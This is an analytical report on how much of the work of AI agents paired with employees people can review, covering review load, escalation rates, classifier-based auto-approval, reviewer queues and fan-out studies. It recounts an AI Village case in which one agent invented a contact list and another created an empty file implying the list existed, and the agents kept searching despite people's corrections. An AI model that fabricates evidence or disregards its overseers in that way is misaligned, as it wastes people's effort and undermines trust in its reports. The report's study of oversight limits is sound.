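# Shadow agents paired with employees: how much of their work people can oversee

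## What shadow agents are and how people oversee them

A shadow agent is an AI agent that works beside one employee and does part of that person's job, in their name or under their account. That person, called the paired employee, is usually the first to oversee it. At least one large company gave an agent to every member of staff in 2026. Somebody has to check what the agents do, but people can check only a limited amount.

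Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, describe an agent as a foundation model (the kind of large AI model behind chatbots) joined to a "harness", which is software that supplies the model with information, carries out the steps it proposes and handles errors. The model and harness operate in a workspace of files, applications, records and messages, and can change what is in it. A chatbot's bad answer has no effect until somebody uses it, whereas an agent may already have sent its bad answer to a customer. For the purpose of oversight, an action is any single step that changes or sends something, such as an edit, a payment or an email. Reading does not count, though agents do a great deal of it.

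### A working day

In an invented example, an account manager named Ines has an agent that can open her mailbox, her calendar, her team's chat and the firm's ticketing system. At two in the morning, a client in Hong Kong writes to ask why a transfer has not settled. The agent reads the message, judges how urgent it is, pulls the records from several systems, drafts a reply and leaves it in a queue. At half past eight, Ines corrects a date in the draft and approves it. By then the agent has also moved two meetings and passed three support tickets to other teams without asking her. She will notice the moved meetings when she looks at her calendar, but she may never notice the tickets.

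At eleven Ines gives a presentation, and the agent answers questions in the meeting chat under a label that identifies it as the author. It cannot answer one question, so it flags that one for her. In the afternoon it updates a customer record and creates a follow-up task. Both changes appear in a log that she could read before she goes home.

Real systems already do most of these things. *Cisco Gave 90,000 Employees an AI Agent. Which Skill Expires First?* (Goryachev, 2026) describes an agent that handles scheduling and ticket routing across Outlook, Webex, Jira and SharePoint. The overnight reply is based on a procedure at the New York bank BNY, described in Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm*. The labelled chat replies and the flagged gap come from DigitalMe, an agent that Microsoft's *Meet DigitalMe* (2026) presents as a "digital twin" of its user.

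Security specialists use "shadow agent" in a different sense. Google Cloud's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026* lists "Shadow Agent" risks among the year's new challenges, and SiliconANGLE (2025) explains that Google means an agent that an employee sets up without permission and that moves company data along routes nobody controls. "Shadow" in that sense means hidden from the employer, whereas in this report it means that the agent follows one person. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Shadow AI Agents*, an unauthorized agent inherits all its employee's permissions and often acts without further approval after the first instruction. An approved agent running under Ines's account would have the same reach, but her firm knows it exists and can require a check before it acts.

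### Twins, acting agents and digital employees

Companies and researchers use various names loosely for these systems, but a system's name matters less than what it can change and whose account it uses.

*From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) defines a "twin agent" as a stand-in for a specific colleague who is absent, and holds that it should never impersonate that colleague or commit actions for them. A twin that only answers questions does harm only when somebody believes its mistakes, but those mistakes are hard to spot. If the twin reports that Ines favours a certain supplier and a colleague finds this odd, the twin's picture of Ines may be incomplete, the colleague may not know her real view, or the model may have made the answer up. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that the colleague cannot tell from outside which of these has happened. They drew this from design discussions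 and have not yet tested it on users, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. It implies that the people who receive a twin's answers are poor judges of them, and the one person who could judge is away. A label saying that an agent wrote the message does not help them much. A link to the document in which Ines stated her view would help more, and Andersson and Elmqvist recommend something similar.

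A shadow agent in the full sense acts under the employee's account, so it can send, edit and book whatever the employee can. Unless the firm labels the agent's actions, its records will attribute them to the employee, including those the employee never saw.

A digital employee has its own account, which makes its actions easier to trace. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) describes BNY's version as a bundle of agents with a login and an email address, so it can work in the bank's systems much as a person would. A digital employee takes over a task, whereas a shadow agent takes over part of one person's job. The digital employee's supervisor need not have done the work before.

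Actual products can fit more than one of these categories. DigitalMe mostly answers questions, but it can also create tasks. Bersin, in *Digital Twins, Digital Employees, And Agents Everywhere*, uses "digital twin" for a system that would carry on an employee's work during a vacation, which goes well beyond answering questions. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied "manager clone agents" in workshops with 23 managers and workers. These agents range from avatars that only project an executive's presence to delegates that make decisions in meetings.

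### How close firms have come to one agent per worker

Bloor Research, a technology consultancy, has something like one digital twin per new worker but few agents that act, on the evidence in MPA's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?* Three years before the article, its chief analyst, Richard Skellett, started building a text-based copy of himself from his meetings, research and presentations. That copy became the template for a company-wide rollout, and the firm now offers a "Digital Me" to every new employee. The uses MPA describes are mostly answering questions and analysis. One analyst's twin covered a maternity leave without a temporary hire, and another analyst used one to manage a phased retirement. Skellett says he hardly ever disagrees with what his twin chooses, but this is his impression of his own product, with no error count to support it. MPA estimates that wide deployment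 of such twins at most organizations is a couple of years away.

Microsoft's DigitalMe began with a team in its IT organization that could not keep up with questions during large training meetings. The agent draws on the same SharePoint sites and Teams channels as its user and replies in Teams or Outlook. In one 60-minute session it handled 158 questions, and Microsoft puts the share of satisfactory answers at around 90%. Employees can now import a template and adapt it, so in principle anyone there could have an agent, but this is optional and far from giving one to every worker. Microsoft reports that more teams use DigitalMe but doesn't say how many people do.

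BNY's digital employees act on live payments, but there are few of them. The bank had dozens in July 2025, when *BNY embraces AI with deployment of digital agents* (McDonald, 2025) put its human headcount at 49,900. Axios counted more than 100 that October, and *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (Picker and Shah, 2026) reported 134 in February 2026. Microsoft's profile of the bank reports nearly 140, or about one for every 350 people in the 2025 headcount. Each digital employee has a human supervisor, and one manager, Rachel Lewis, oversees nine of them along with thousands of staff.

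The best evidence for firms in general is a survey of 132 enterprises that MIT's Center for Information Systems Research ran in September 2025. The center's *Leveraging Digital Colleagues for Enterprise Value* covers AI systems that work alongside people, perform tasks autonomously and seek human approval for consequential decisions. It gives two figures for active use, "over a fifth" and 34%, and does not reconcile them. Another third of the enterprises were testing such systems, and 9% (about a dozen) had begun to integrate them formally. The survey counted enterprises, not agents, so a company with a single system in one department could report active use. Respondents also disagreed on whether AI agents belonged in the category.

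The closest case to one acting agent per worker is Cisco, the network equipment maker. Estrada (2026) reported in *Cisco is rolling out AI agents* that the company plans to give all of its roughly 90,000 employees a personal agent, and Goryachev dates the launch of MyAgent to August 27, 2026. It is less clear how much the agents do. Cisco's finance chief told Estrada that he uses his mainly to compare the company's results with those of its peers, which is analysis, not action in the sense used here.

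The consultancy McKinsey has also moved some way towards the ratio. In January 2026, its head, Bob Sternfels, counted 25,000 agents beside 40,000 people (Sharma, 2026, *McKinsey Workforce*). He expected every employee to have at least one agent within 18 months, according to Market Realist. This total does not show how many agents belong to one person and how many serve a whole department. Most companies are much further behind. In McKinsey's survey of 1,719 respondents in May and June 2026, 12% were scaling up agents in IT, where this was most common, and 3% in manufacturing (IDM, *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*).

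### Before, during and after

A person can check an agent's action before it happens, while the work is going on, or once it is over. Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish verification during execution from verification afterwards, and they note that people, programs and other AI models can all do the checking. For example, a program can allow an action, block it or pass it to a person.

Approval beforehand is the strictest of these. The agent prepares an action and waits for a person to approve or reject it, a pause known as an escalation. BNY relied on it from early on. Fast Company's *A look at how this bank is leading the AI workforce revolution* (2025) describes AI workers that could write a software patch but install it only after a human manager had approved it. The bank's first digital employee for payments works the same way. It reads the address on a cross-border payment, calls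 a mapping service to find out whether "York" is in Britain, South Africa or Western Australia, validates the country code and submits the corrected payment to a person. A wrong York does no harm if the reviewer notices it. But waiting for approval causes delays, and Ines's client in Hong Kong had to wait until she got to her desk.

One way to oversee an agent is to let it work while a person watches, ready to step in. Supervisors at BNY have a live dashboard showing volumes, cycle times, missed transactions and approval outcomes. A dashboard like this will show a sudden jump in failures, but not a single plausible payment going to the wrong country, because the totals will still look normal. Agents can also work too fast for a person to check each item. DigitalMe handled 158 questions in an hour, about one every 23 seconds, while the person best placed to read the answers was busy presenting.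 An adviser at Google Cloud says more generally that broad permissions, policed by controls that detect trouble after it starts, may no longer be enough when agents act this fast.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards doesn't delay it. When Ines reads the log at five o'clock, she can return a meeting to its original time and reassign a ticket, but she can't unsend an email. Unlike the other checks, later review lets a reviewer compare many finished cases and see a pattern. The team behind BNY's payments agent noticed that reviewers kept sending back some of its responses. The reviewers sent back these responses, which weren't wrong, because they were used to how people had done the job before.

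Most enterprises in the MIT CISR survey kept people "in the loop" for most of their systems' decisions. The phrase is vague, since it could describe a manager who must approve every payment or one who glances at a dashboard.

### Base rate, catch rate and false alarms

Judging any of these checks takes three quantities. Suppose Ines's agent prepares 1,000 actions over some weeks and 20 of them are harmful or wrong. The base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful or wrong, is then 2%. Suppose also that she reviews every one before it goes out, with these results:

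| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines stops it | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Ines lets it through | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Her catch rate is the share of harmful actions reaching her that she stops, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The 49 harmless actions she held up are false alarms, like the sound responses that BNY's reviewers sent back. She held up only one harmless action in twenty, but three quarters of the actions she stopped were harmless because harmful actions were so rare (a low base rate). The proportion of false alarms rises as the agent improves. If only 2 actions in 1,000 were harmful and Ines reviewed exactly as before, she would raise about 50 false alarms for one or two real catches.

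The catch rate also covers only the harmful actions that Ines checks. If half of the 20 were calendar changes and ticket transfers that she never sees, she would stop 8 of the 20 at the same catch rate.

All of these numbers can vary. DigitalMe's result implies that about one answer in ten was unsatisfactory, a far higher base rate than 2%, though an unsatisfactory answer may only be incomplete. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, cite research by Emma Wiles of Boston University in which people caught 18% fewer errors when they believed the work came from an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. With the same 18% drop, Ines would catch 13 harmful actions instead of 16 and miss 7 instead of 4.

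One person can perhaps cope with that. A company of Cisco's size, with 90,000 agents each preparing a thousand such actions, would have 90 million to review, 1.8 million of them harmful. The reviewers would be the same 90,000 people who had taken on agents to save time. These rates are invented, but the same problem would arise at other rates. The amount of careful checking people can do may limit what such a workforce can safely be allowed to do.

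## Estimating how much review the agents create

A company can estimate how much checking its agents will need before it switches them on. It has to know how many agents there are, how many actions each takes in a day, what share of those actions must wait for a person (the escalation rate) and how long a person takes to judge one:

review load = agents × actions per agent per day × escalation rate × minutes per review

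Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company has 1,000 employees with one agent each, and that a review takes 2 minutes.

| Actions per agent per day | Escalation rate | Company's review load per day | Load per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | 10,000 hours | 10 hours |
| 300 | 5% | 500 hours | 30 minutes |
| 3,000 | 5% | 5,000 hours | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.5% | 500 hours | 30 minutes |

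Employees can't review every action, because that would take 10,000 hours a day and 1,000 people working eight hours each have only 8,000. If the agents escalate 5% of actions, each employee gets 15 reviews a day. At two minutes each, these take half an hour, which most people could fit around their other work. But if the agents then take on ten times as much work, the same 5% becomes 150 reviews and fills most of the working day. To get back to half an hour, the company would have to escalate only one action in 200, or its staff would have to judge each one in 12 seconds.

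The number of employees doesn't affect the last column. Pairing fixes the number of agents per person, so a company that doubles its staff also doubles its agents. Hiring reduces each person's review load only if the new people come without agents. Each person's load grows with how much their agent does. (The next section covers the further problems of running several agents at once.) The same calculation works for checks made after the event, with the share of actions sampled in place of the escalation rate.

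### What agents add when they deal with each other

The estimate so far assumes that each agent works alone, but Ines's agent passes tickets to other teams, where her colleagues' agents may act on them. Suppose each action leads on average to 0.2 further actions by other agents, and those lead to more at the same rate. The 300 actions become 300 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 375, and the daily half hour of review becomes 37.5 minutes. At 0.5 further actions per action, the total is 600 actions and an hour of review. At 1 or above, the activity keeps growing until something stops it, such as a spending limit. These ratios are invented, but a company could calculate its own from its logs.

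Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, that activity compounds as the number of agents grows. This can happen, but it doesn't have to. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, most of which will never exchange a message. If each agent deals with a dozen others, the load per person stays the same as the company grows. It rises only if agents in bigger companies have more contacts.

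Interaction between agents can also create work that nobody wanted. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, an experiment in which agents have their own computers and share a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organizing an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it contained the list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. All four spent more than eight hours each over four days looking for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them that the list did not exist.

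A reviewer who saw any one of those searches would probably have approved it, since there is nothing wrong with looking for a file. To spot the mistake, the reviewer would have had to trace the list through several agents' records and find that it had no source. Interaction between agents can therefore increase the minutes per review as well as the number of actions. If checking a second agent's log lengthens each review from two minutes to four, the review load doubles even if the number of actions stays the same.

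### What agents do in a day

The best measurements come from coding agents, which read and edit a programmer's files and run commands on the computer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average, and sometimes to more than 100 actions. A typical session had about four instructions, so roughly 40 actions.

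People who knew their subject gave agents more work per instruction. Sessions that Anthropic's classifier rated as expert averaged 12 actions and 3,200 words per instruction, compared with about 5 and 600 for novices. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites 12 actions and 3,200 words as the figures for a single user task, but they apply only to experts. The employees best able to judge an agent's work may therefore also have the most to review.

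Other records give similar averages. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) logged 43 developers' use of Claude Code and of Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. They found an average of 10.8 tool calls per request, where a tool call is a single action such as opening a file or running a command. *TraceDance* (2026) reports an average of 52.4 tool calls and 5.8 user messages per Claude Code session, or about nine calls per message. Requests vary widely, however. Half of those in Zhu and colleagues' data needed no more than two tool calls, while the top 1% needed at least 113. Most requests are therefore easy to follow, and a small number of long ones create much of the work to be reviewed.

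Counting an employee's requests also misses whatever an agent starts by itself. *TraceDance* includes OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose users wrote only 31% of the messages that set it to work. Software generated the rest, including scheduled prompts that arrive whether or not anyone is there. Similarly, a client's email set Ines's agent to work at two in the morning.

None of these studies reports actions per employee per day, but a rough estimate is possible. Zhu and colleagues' average session contained 101 tool calls and lasted 1.8 hours, counting any pause longer than an hour as one hour, which gives about 56 calls an hour. Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, so a five-day week would bring about 225 tool calls a day. This estimate combines data from two groups of users. In Zhu and colleagues' data alone, 43 developers made about 430,000 tool calls in eight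 months, or around 60 each per working day, which is too low if some of them recorded only part of the period. Both figures include reading, which does not count as an action here. The 300 actions in the example are therefore on the high side for an agent that works only alongside its user, though an agent that also ran overnight could exceed them.

### How long it takes to read what they did

Agents write much faster than people read. Long and colleagues take an average reading speed of 238 words a minute from a 2019 review by Marc Brysbaert and convert it to about 5.3 tokens a second, where a token is about three quarters of a word. Zhu and colleagues measured median output of 46.8 tokens a second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex. The agents were therefore six to nine times as fast, although some of their output was internal reasoning that users could not read.

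At 238 words a minute, the 2,400 words that follow an average instruction take ten minutes to read. Spread over ten actions, that is a minute each, so a two-minute review leaves a minute to decide whether the action is right. Two minutes is therefore a reasonable guess for simple actions, but too short when the reviewer has to consult another document. This estimate is still the least certain number in the formula, because none of these studies timed a careful review.

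Developers can keep up with the typical request, but on long ones they must skim, wait for a summary or take much longer. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median gap before a user's next message was 1.4 minutes, long enough to read about 330 words. A request of median length has two steps of about 214 tokens each, or about 320 words in total, so a user could just about read everything. In the same time, a user could read only a seventh of the 2,400 words in Anthropic's average.

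### How often agents stop for a person

The escalation rate has changed more in the past year than anything else in the formula. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that the median turn, the stretch between Claude Code starting work and stopping, lasted 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January, then shortened slightly. New users let the agent run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

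Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The interruptions suggest that experienced users were paying some attention. But these users may have been giving the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and it is unclear how many of the other 91% of turns anyone watched. Among Anthropic's business customers, people had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and Anthropic considers both figures overestimates.

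Six months later, manual approval had become even rarer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off, and that users who still received requests approved 97% of them. In August the company made "auto mode" the default on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, an AI model called a classifier sorts actions into safe and risky to determine which can go ahead. When it blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

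For most of these users, then, software now sets the escalation rate, which can be very low. At Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions. If each of those sessions had one block, and sessions had the usual 40 or so actions, the classifier blocked about one action in 400. At 300 actions a day, an employee would spend a minute and a half on reviews, even if every block reached a person. That is far less than the half hour in the example, but only because the company is trusting the classifier with the other 399 actions.

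A company could instead require review only for actions it cannot undo. In Anthropic's February study, 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, there would be two or three reviews a day, taking about five minutes in total. An office agent would probably need more reviews, because nearly half of the tool calls in the study came from software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to reverse. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which is routine for an agent like Ines's. The 0.8% figure also relies on Claude's classification of the calls, made without access to what happened afterwards.

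Any of these estimates should include the time people spend answering the agent's questions. When Anthropic sorted the reasons why Claude Code stopped, only 11% were requests for approval. In 35% of cases it stopped so the user could choose between approaches, in 13% because the user's request was unclear, and in 12% because it lacked a password or some other form of access. Choosing between two approaches may well take longer than approving a command.

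### Waiting for a reviewer

Even a company with enough hours for its reviews can keep agents waiting. Consider one reviewer whose requests arrive at random and who needs 2 minutes on average, sometimes much more and sometimes much less. The average wait before a review begins is

2 minutes × share of time busy ÷ share of time free

If reviews take 2 minutes on average, a request to a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time waits an average of 8 minutes (2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2). At 95%, the average wait is 38 minutes. The workload rises only from 24 requests an hour to 28.5, but a reviewer with so little free time takes a long while to recover when several requests arrive together. Variation in review times also adds to the waits, which would be half as long if every review took exactly 2 minutes.

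When requests take more time than the reviewer has, the wait keeps growing. In the tenfold example, an employee who has two hours a day for five hours of reviews falls three hours further behind each day.

When two reviewers who are each busy 80% of the time share one queue, the average wait falls from 8 minutes to about 3.6, because a request can go to whichever of them is free. Pairing removes this advantage, since an agent's requests normally go to one person, who may be the only one who knows the client.

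The queue formula fits a central review team better than Ines. She has 30 minutes of reviews in an eight-hour day, so she is rarely busy with one when the next arrives. Her client in Hong Kong waited six and a half hours because Ines was asleep. Agents that work through the night also deliver their requests in a batch, so the fifteenth request waits 28 minutes after she sits down, even if the rest of her day is light.

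A long queue may also never form, because a reviewer under pressure can simply hurry. If the one who is busy 95% of the time cuts each review from 2 minutes to 1, the average wait drops from 38 minutes to less than one. The agents' users would be delighted, and nothing in the waiting times would reveal that the checks had become worse. Reid and colleagues call this kind of breakdown "oversight saturation": agents do more than people can follow, and scrutiny weakens while approvals continue. They warn that it can go on for a long time before any particular failure gets through. (A later section deals with what happens to attention.)

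Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum load for each reviewer, by level of risk and period of time, and slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers when the load exceeds it. They would track the time spent on each item as well as the age of the queue, which should reveal when a reviewer is keeping up only by rushing. Their advice is based on research into automation and fatigue, not on trials in offices, and they do not say what the maximum should be. The arithmetic above suggests leaving a good margin, because waits climb steeply beyond 80%.

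### Whether review already limits output

If review were the limit, faster agents would produce more drafts but no more finished work. Surveys at least show that checking takes a noticeable amount of time. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* reports that workers spend 6.4 hours a week making AI useful, including 2.2 hours supervising its output. Supervision therefore takes about 26 minutes a day, close to the half hour in the example. The same workers say AI saves them 11 hours a week. According to HR Dive, the survey covered 6,000 full-time digital workers in the United States, Britain and Australia.

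The survey is decent evidence that checking takes people hours, but its estimate of how many is weak. Glean sells workplace AI, and people are poor at estimating their own time. Paul Leonardi, a co-author of the survey, said in the Miami Herald that most people do not realize how long they spend on the tools to get the savings they report. In Glean's announcement on Business Wire, 55% of workers say they have sent a digital twin to a meeting. Few companies seem to have twins capable of that, so some respondents may have been thinking of note-taking software. Even if the survey's figures are accurate, a worker who saves 11 hours and spends 2.2 on supervision has not reached the limit of what they can oversee.

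Programmers feel the pressure more. They normally submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, conducted in July and August. The median respondent reviewed for 6 to 10 hours a week, or between one and two hours a day. Those who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up. The survey recruited people who had recently commented on code, so the sample leans towards active reviewers, but they are the people who would face a bottleneck.

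Review has also slowed down, according to data from the analytics company Faros AI cited in two papers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that in Faros AI's 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers, review time rose by 91% on teams that used AI heavily, while the average pull request grew by 154%. These teams still merged 98% more pull requests, so slower review had not capped their output. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that by May 2026, in a panel of 22,000 developers, review time was growing several times faster than the productivity gains.

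Approvals during the work may slow agents down more than the final review does. Anthropic found that business customers using auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests. This would be expected if waiting for approval had been slowing them down, though keen users may both adopt auto mode early and produce more anyway. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, waiting for the person took up 64% of the time, even with each pause capped at an hour. People spent some of that time reading carefully and were probably away from work for some of it.

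*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a bottleneck. It examined public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that pull requests written by agents went through several times faster than those written by people. A lack of review does not fully explain the difference. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human work, and reviewers still did not hold them up.

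The value of those checks is harder to judge. In 40% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 22% for human pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues found that whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. A paired employee like Ines is in the same position as that developer, so most of her agent's work goes unreviewed unless her own approval counts as a review.

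Reviews also seem to be getting less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) followed AI projects from 224 organizations on GitHub and found that the median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. Over roughly the same period, the rate of comments on pull requests that used AI fell to 36% of its earlier level. The rate on those with no trace of AI fell to 46%, so reviewers seem to have cut back on everything. This pattern is consistent with reviewers keeping up by giving each change less attention, though fewer comments could also mean cleaner code. Newman and colleagues mention a company that told its staff to double their output with AI. The review load also doubled, and AI reviewers largely replaced the human ones. In cases like these, human review doesn't limit output, because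 people are doing less of it.

An organization can instead protect its reviewers by limiting how much work is produced. If anyone can submit work, a cap on each person still lets the total grow as more people join. A company with one agent per employee knows how many agents it has, so a daily cap on each agent's actions would also cap the total.

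## How many agents one person can supervise at once

Pairing gives each employee one agent, but some people will oversee several. One BNY manager already supervises nine digital employees, and programmers often run a few coding agents side by side. Roboticists began studying the same problem about twenty years ago, when they wanted one operator to run a group of robots. They call the number of machines one person can keep usefully at work the fan-out. They usually calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a machine works well unattended, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to put it back on course.

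fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent works for 15 minutes before it needs attention, and its supervisor takes 5 minutes to deal with it. During those 15 minutes the supervisor can deal with three other agents, so the fan-out is 15 ÷ 5 + 1 = 4. Four agents take up all of the supervisor's time, a quarter each, so an employee who needs three quarters of the day for their own job can run only one.

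### Where the formula comes from

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that travels in whatever direction its user sets until it meets a rock or a tree, then stops and waits. They defined neglect time as how long the robot's performance stays above an acceptable minimum after its user looks away. They calculated the share of the user's attention that one robot takes, which in the example above is 5 ÷ (5 + 15), or a quarter. The fan-out is 1 divided by that share. They wrote "interaction effort" instead of interaction time because most of the effort is mental and nobody can see when it starts or stops. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) applied the same idea to multitasking in general, since a user's spare attention can go to other work as well as to more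 robots.

*Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, instead divides activity time by interaction time. Activity time is how long a machine makes progress after an instruction, including any work it does while the person is still dealing with it. If the agent in the example keeps working during the 5 minutes the supervisor spends on it, its activity time is 20 minutes and the fan-out is again 4. If it stops during those 5 minutes, as an agent does when it is waiting for an answer, its activity time is 15 minutes and the fan-out is 3. The supervisor looks after four agents either way, but in the second case only three are working at any moment.

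Neglect time is hard to measure in advance. Olsen and Wood first tried leaving robots alone with random goals, and measured times much longer than those in actual use. Users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short errands because they didn't trust it with long ones. A company that takes its agents' neglect time from a vendor's demonstration could easily overestimate it in the same way.

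### Robots in mazes

To test their formula, Olsen and Wood gave each person 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and measured how many were making progress on average. Eight people at a time competed for cash prizes by racing to find ten targets in a maze. Earlier volunteers, who were paid however well they did, often ran fewer robots than they could have. The robots differed in how they dealt with obstacles.

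| Robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, small screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a route around it | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

More capable robots allowed a much higher fan-out, as the formula predicts. But one person could keep four, five or nine of the same planning robots at work, depending on the maze and the size of the screen. Screen size mattered because users had to scroll on the small screen to find their robots.

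Faster robots lowered the fan-out because they reached the next obstacle sooner. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times as fast, the average number at work fell from 4.4 to 1.6. Together, the fast robots must still have covered about 80% more ground than the slow ones. Fan-out is therefore a poor measure of a supervisor's output, and a company that rewarded people for running many agents might encourage them to use slow ones.

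The formula also treats interaction time as fixed, but with the bouncing robots, the effort per interaction was about 40% higher when 4.4 were at work than when 1.6 were. Olsen and Wood attributed the increase to watching the group, picking out the robot that needed help and remembering what it had been doing. Those tasks take more effort with more machines, whereas solving the problem and giving the command do not. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues proposed a model that they found more accurate than earlier ones, most of which rely on neglect time.

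### Drones that wait for attention

Even if the times are right, a fan-out of 4 assumes that each agent needs help exactly when its turn comes. Real agents don't take turns, so some will have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

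If each agent in the example waits 5 minutes for attention, the fan-out falls to 15 ÷ (5 + 5) + 1 = 2.5. The researchers also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four agents that each take a quarter of a supervisor's time would keep that person busy all the time, so a 70% limit allows only 2.8 agents, which is close to the 2.5 calculated above.

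Whether 2.5 is the right answer depends on why the agents wait. If an agent waits because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it has stopped, both lose those 5 minutes. Each agent then takes up 10 of every 25 minutes of the supervisor's time, and 2.5 is correct. But if an agent waits because the supervisor is busy with another one, the supervisor loses no time and can handle five agents in 25 minutes, each idle for a fifth of that time. Cummings and Mitchell count both kinds of waiting against the operator, which makes sense for a drone over hostile territory, but an office might accept five agents that are sometimes idle.

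In their experiment, drones waited mostly because the operator had not noticed that they needed help. Twelve people, most with military and flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Each person did one half-hour session with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. A drone waited 35 seconds on average when the operator was busy with another, but 264 seconds when the operator had not realized it needed help. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

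Counting the delays cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The cut was 36% with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators struggled most with a version that predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. They spent so long improving the schedule that they overlooked drones already in trouble. Only three people used each version, so this comparison is tentative. People failed to keep up with four drones, but because everyone had four, the experiment can't show the number at which the trouble began. Earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell cite put the limit at 1 to 12 aircraft and 1 to 8 ground vehicles.

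Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that vehicles waited longer for attention when their operator was busier, and their simulation matched real results better when it included this effect. A planner therefore can't use the waiting time measured with two agents to predict what would happen with six, because each extra agent makes the supervisor busier, which makes all the others wait longer.

### Why one person can serve 43 driverless cars

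Waymo's driverless taxis have a far higher ratio of machines to people. In February 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). This appears to be the latest available ratio. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) reported that Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by September but keeping its exact fleet sizes private, so the ratio may have changed.

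When a Waymo car's software has low confidence about how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who replies with advice that the software can accept or reject. Assistants respond to these requests instead of watching 43 screens for signs of trouble, which removes most of the delay that Cummings and Mitchell found. Assistants aren't assigned fixed groups of cars, so a request can presumably go to whoever is free.

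The questions must also be short or rare. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars give over 400,000 rides in that time. The average ride can therefore use at most about 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time, and probably uses much less. Nobody outside the industry can check the actual figure, because Waymo and six other companies all refused to say how often their assistants step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

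Several of the companies told Markey's office that their vehicles are designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they cannot contact an assistant in time. An office agent has a similar fallback if it pauses before sending an email, but not if it sends the email first and reports it later.

The ratio also makes the company look slightly better than it should, because it counts only the people on duty rather than everyone employed. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four people on 40-hour weeks. Waymo would need about 300 assistants to keep 70 on duty, which makes about ten vehicles per employee. A firm whose agents work overnight would have to make the same calculation if it wanted someone on duty to answer them.

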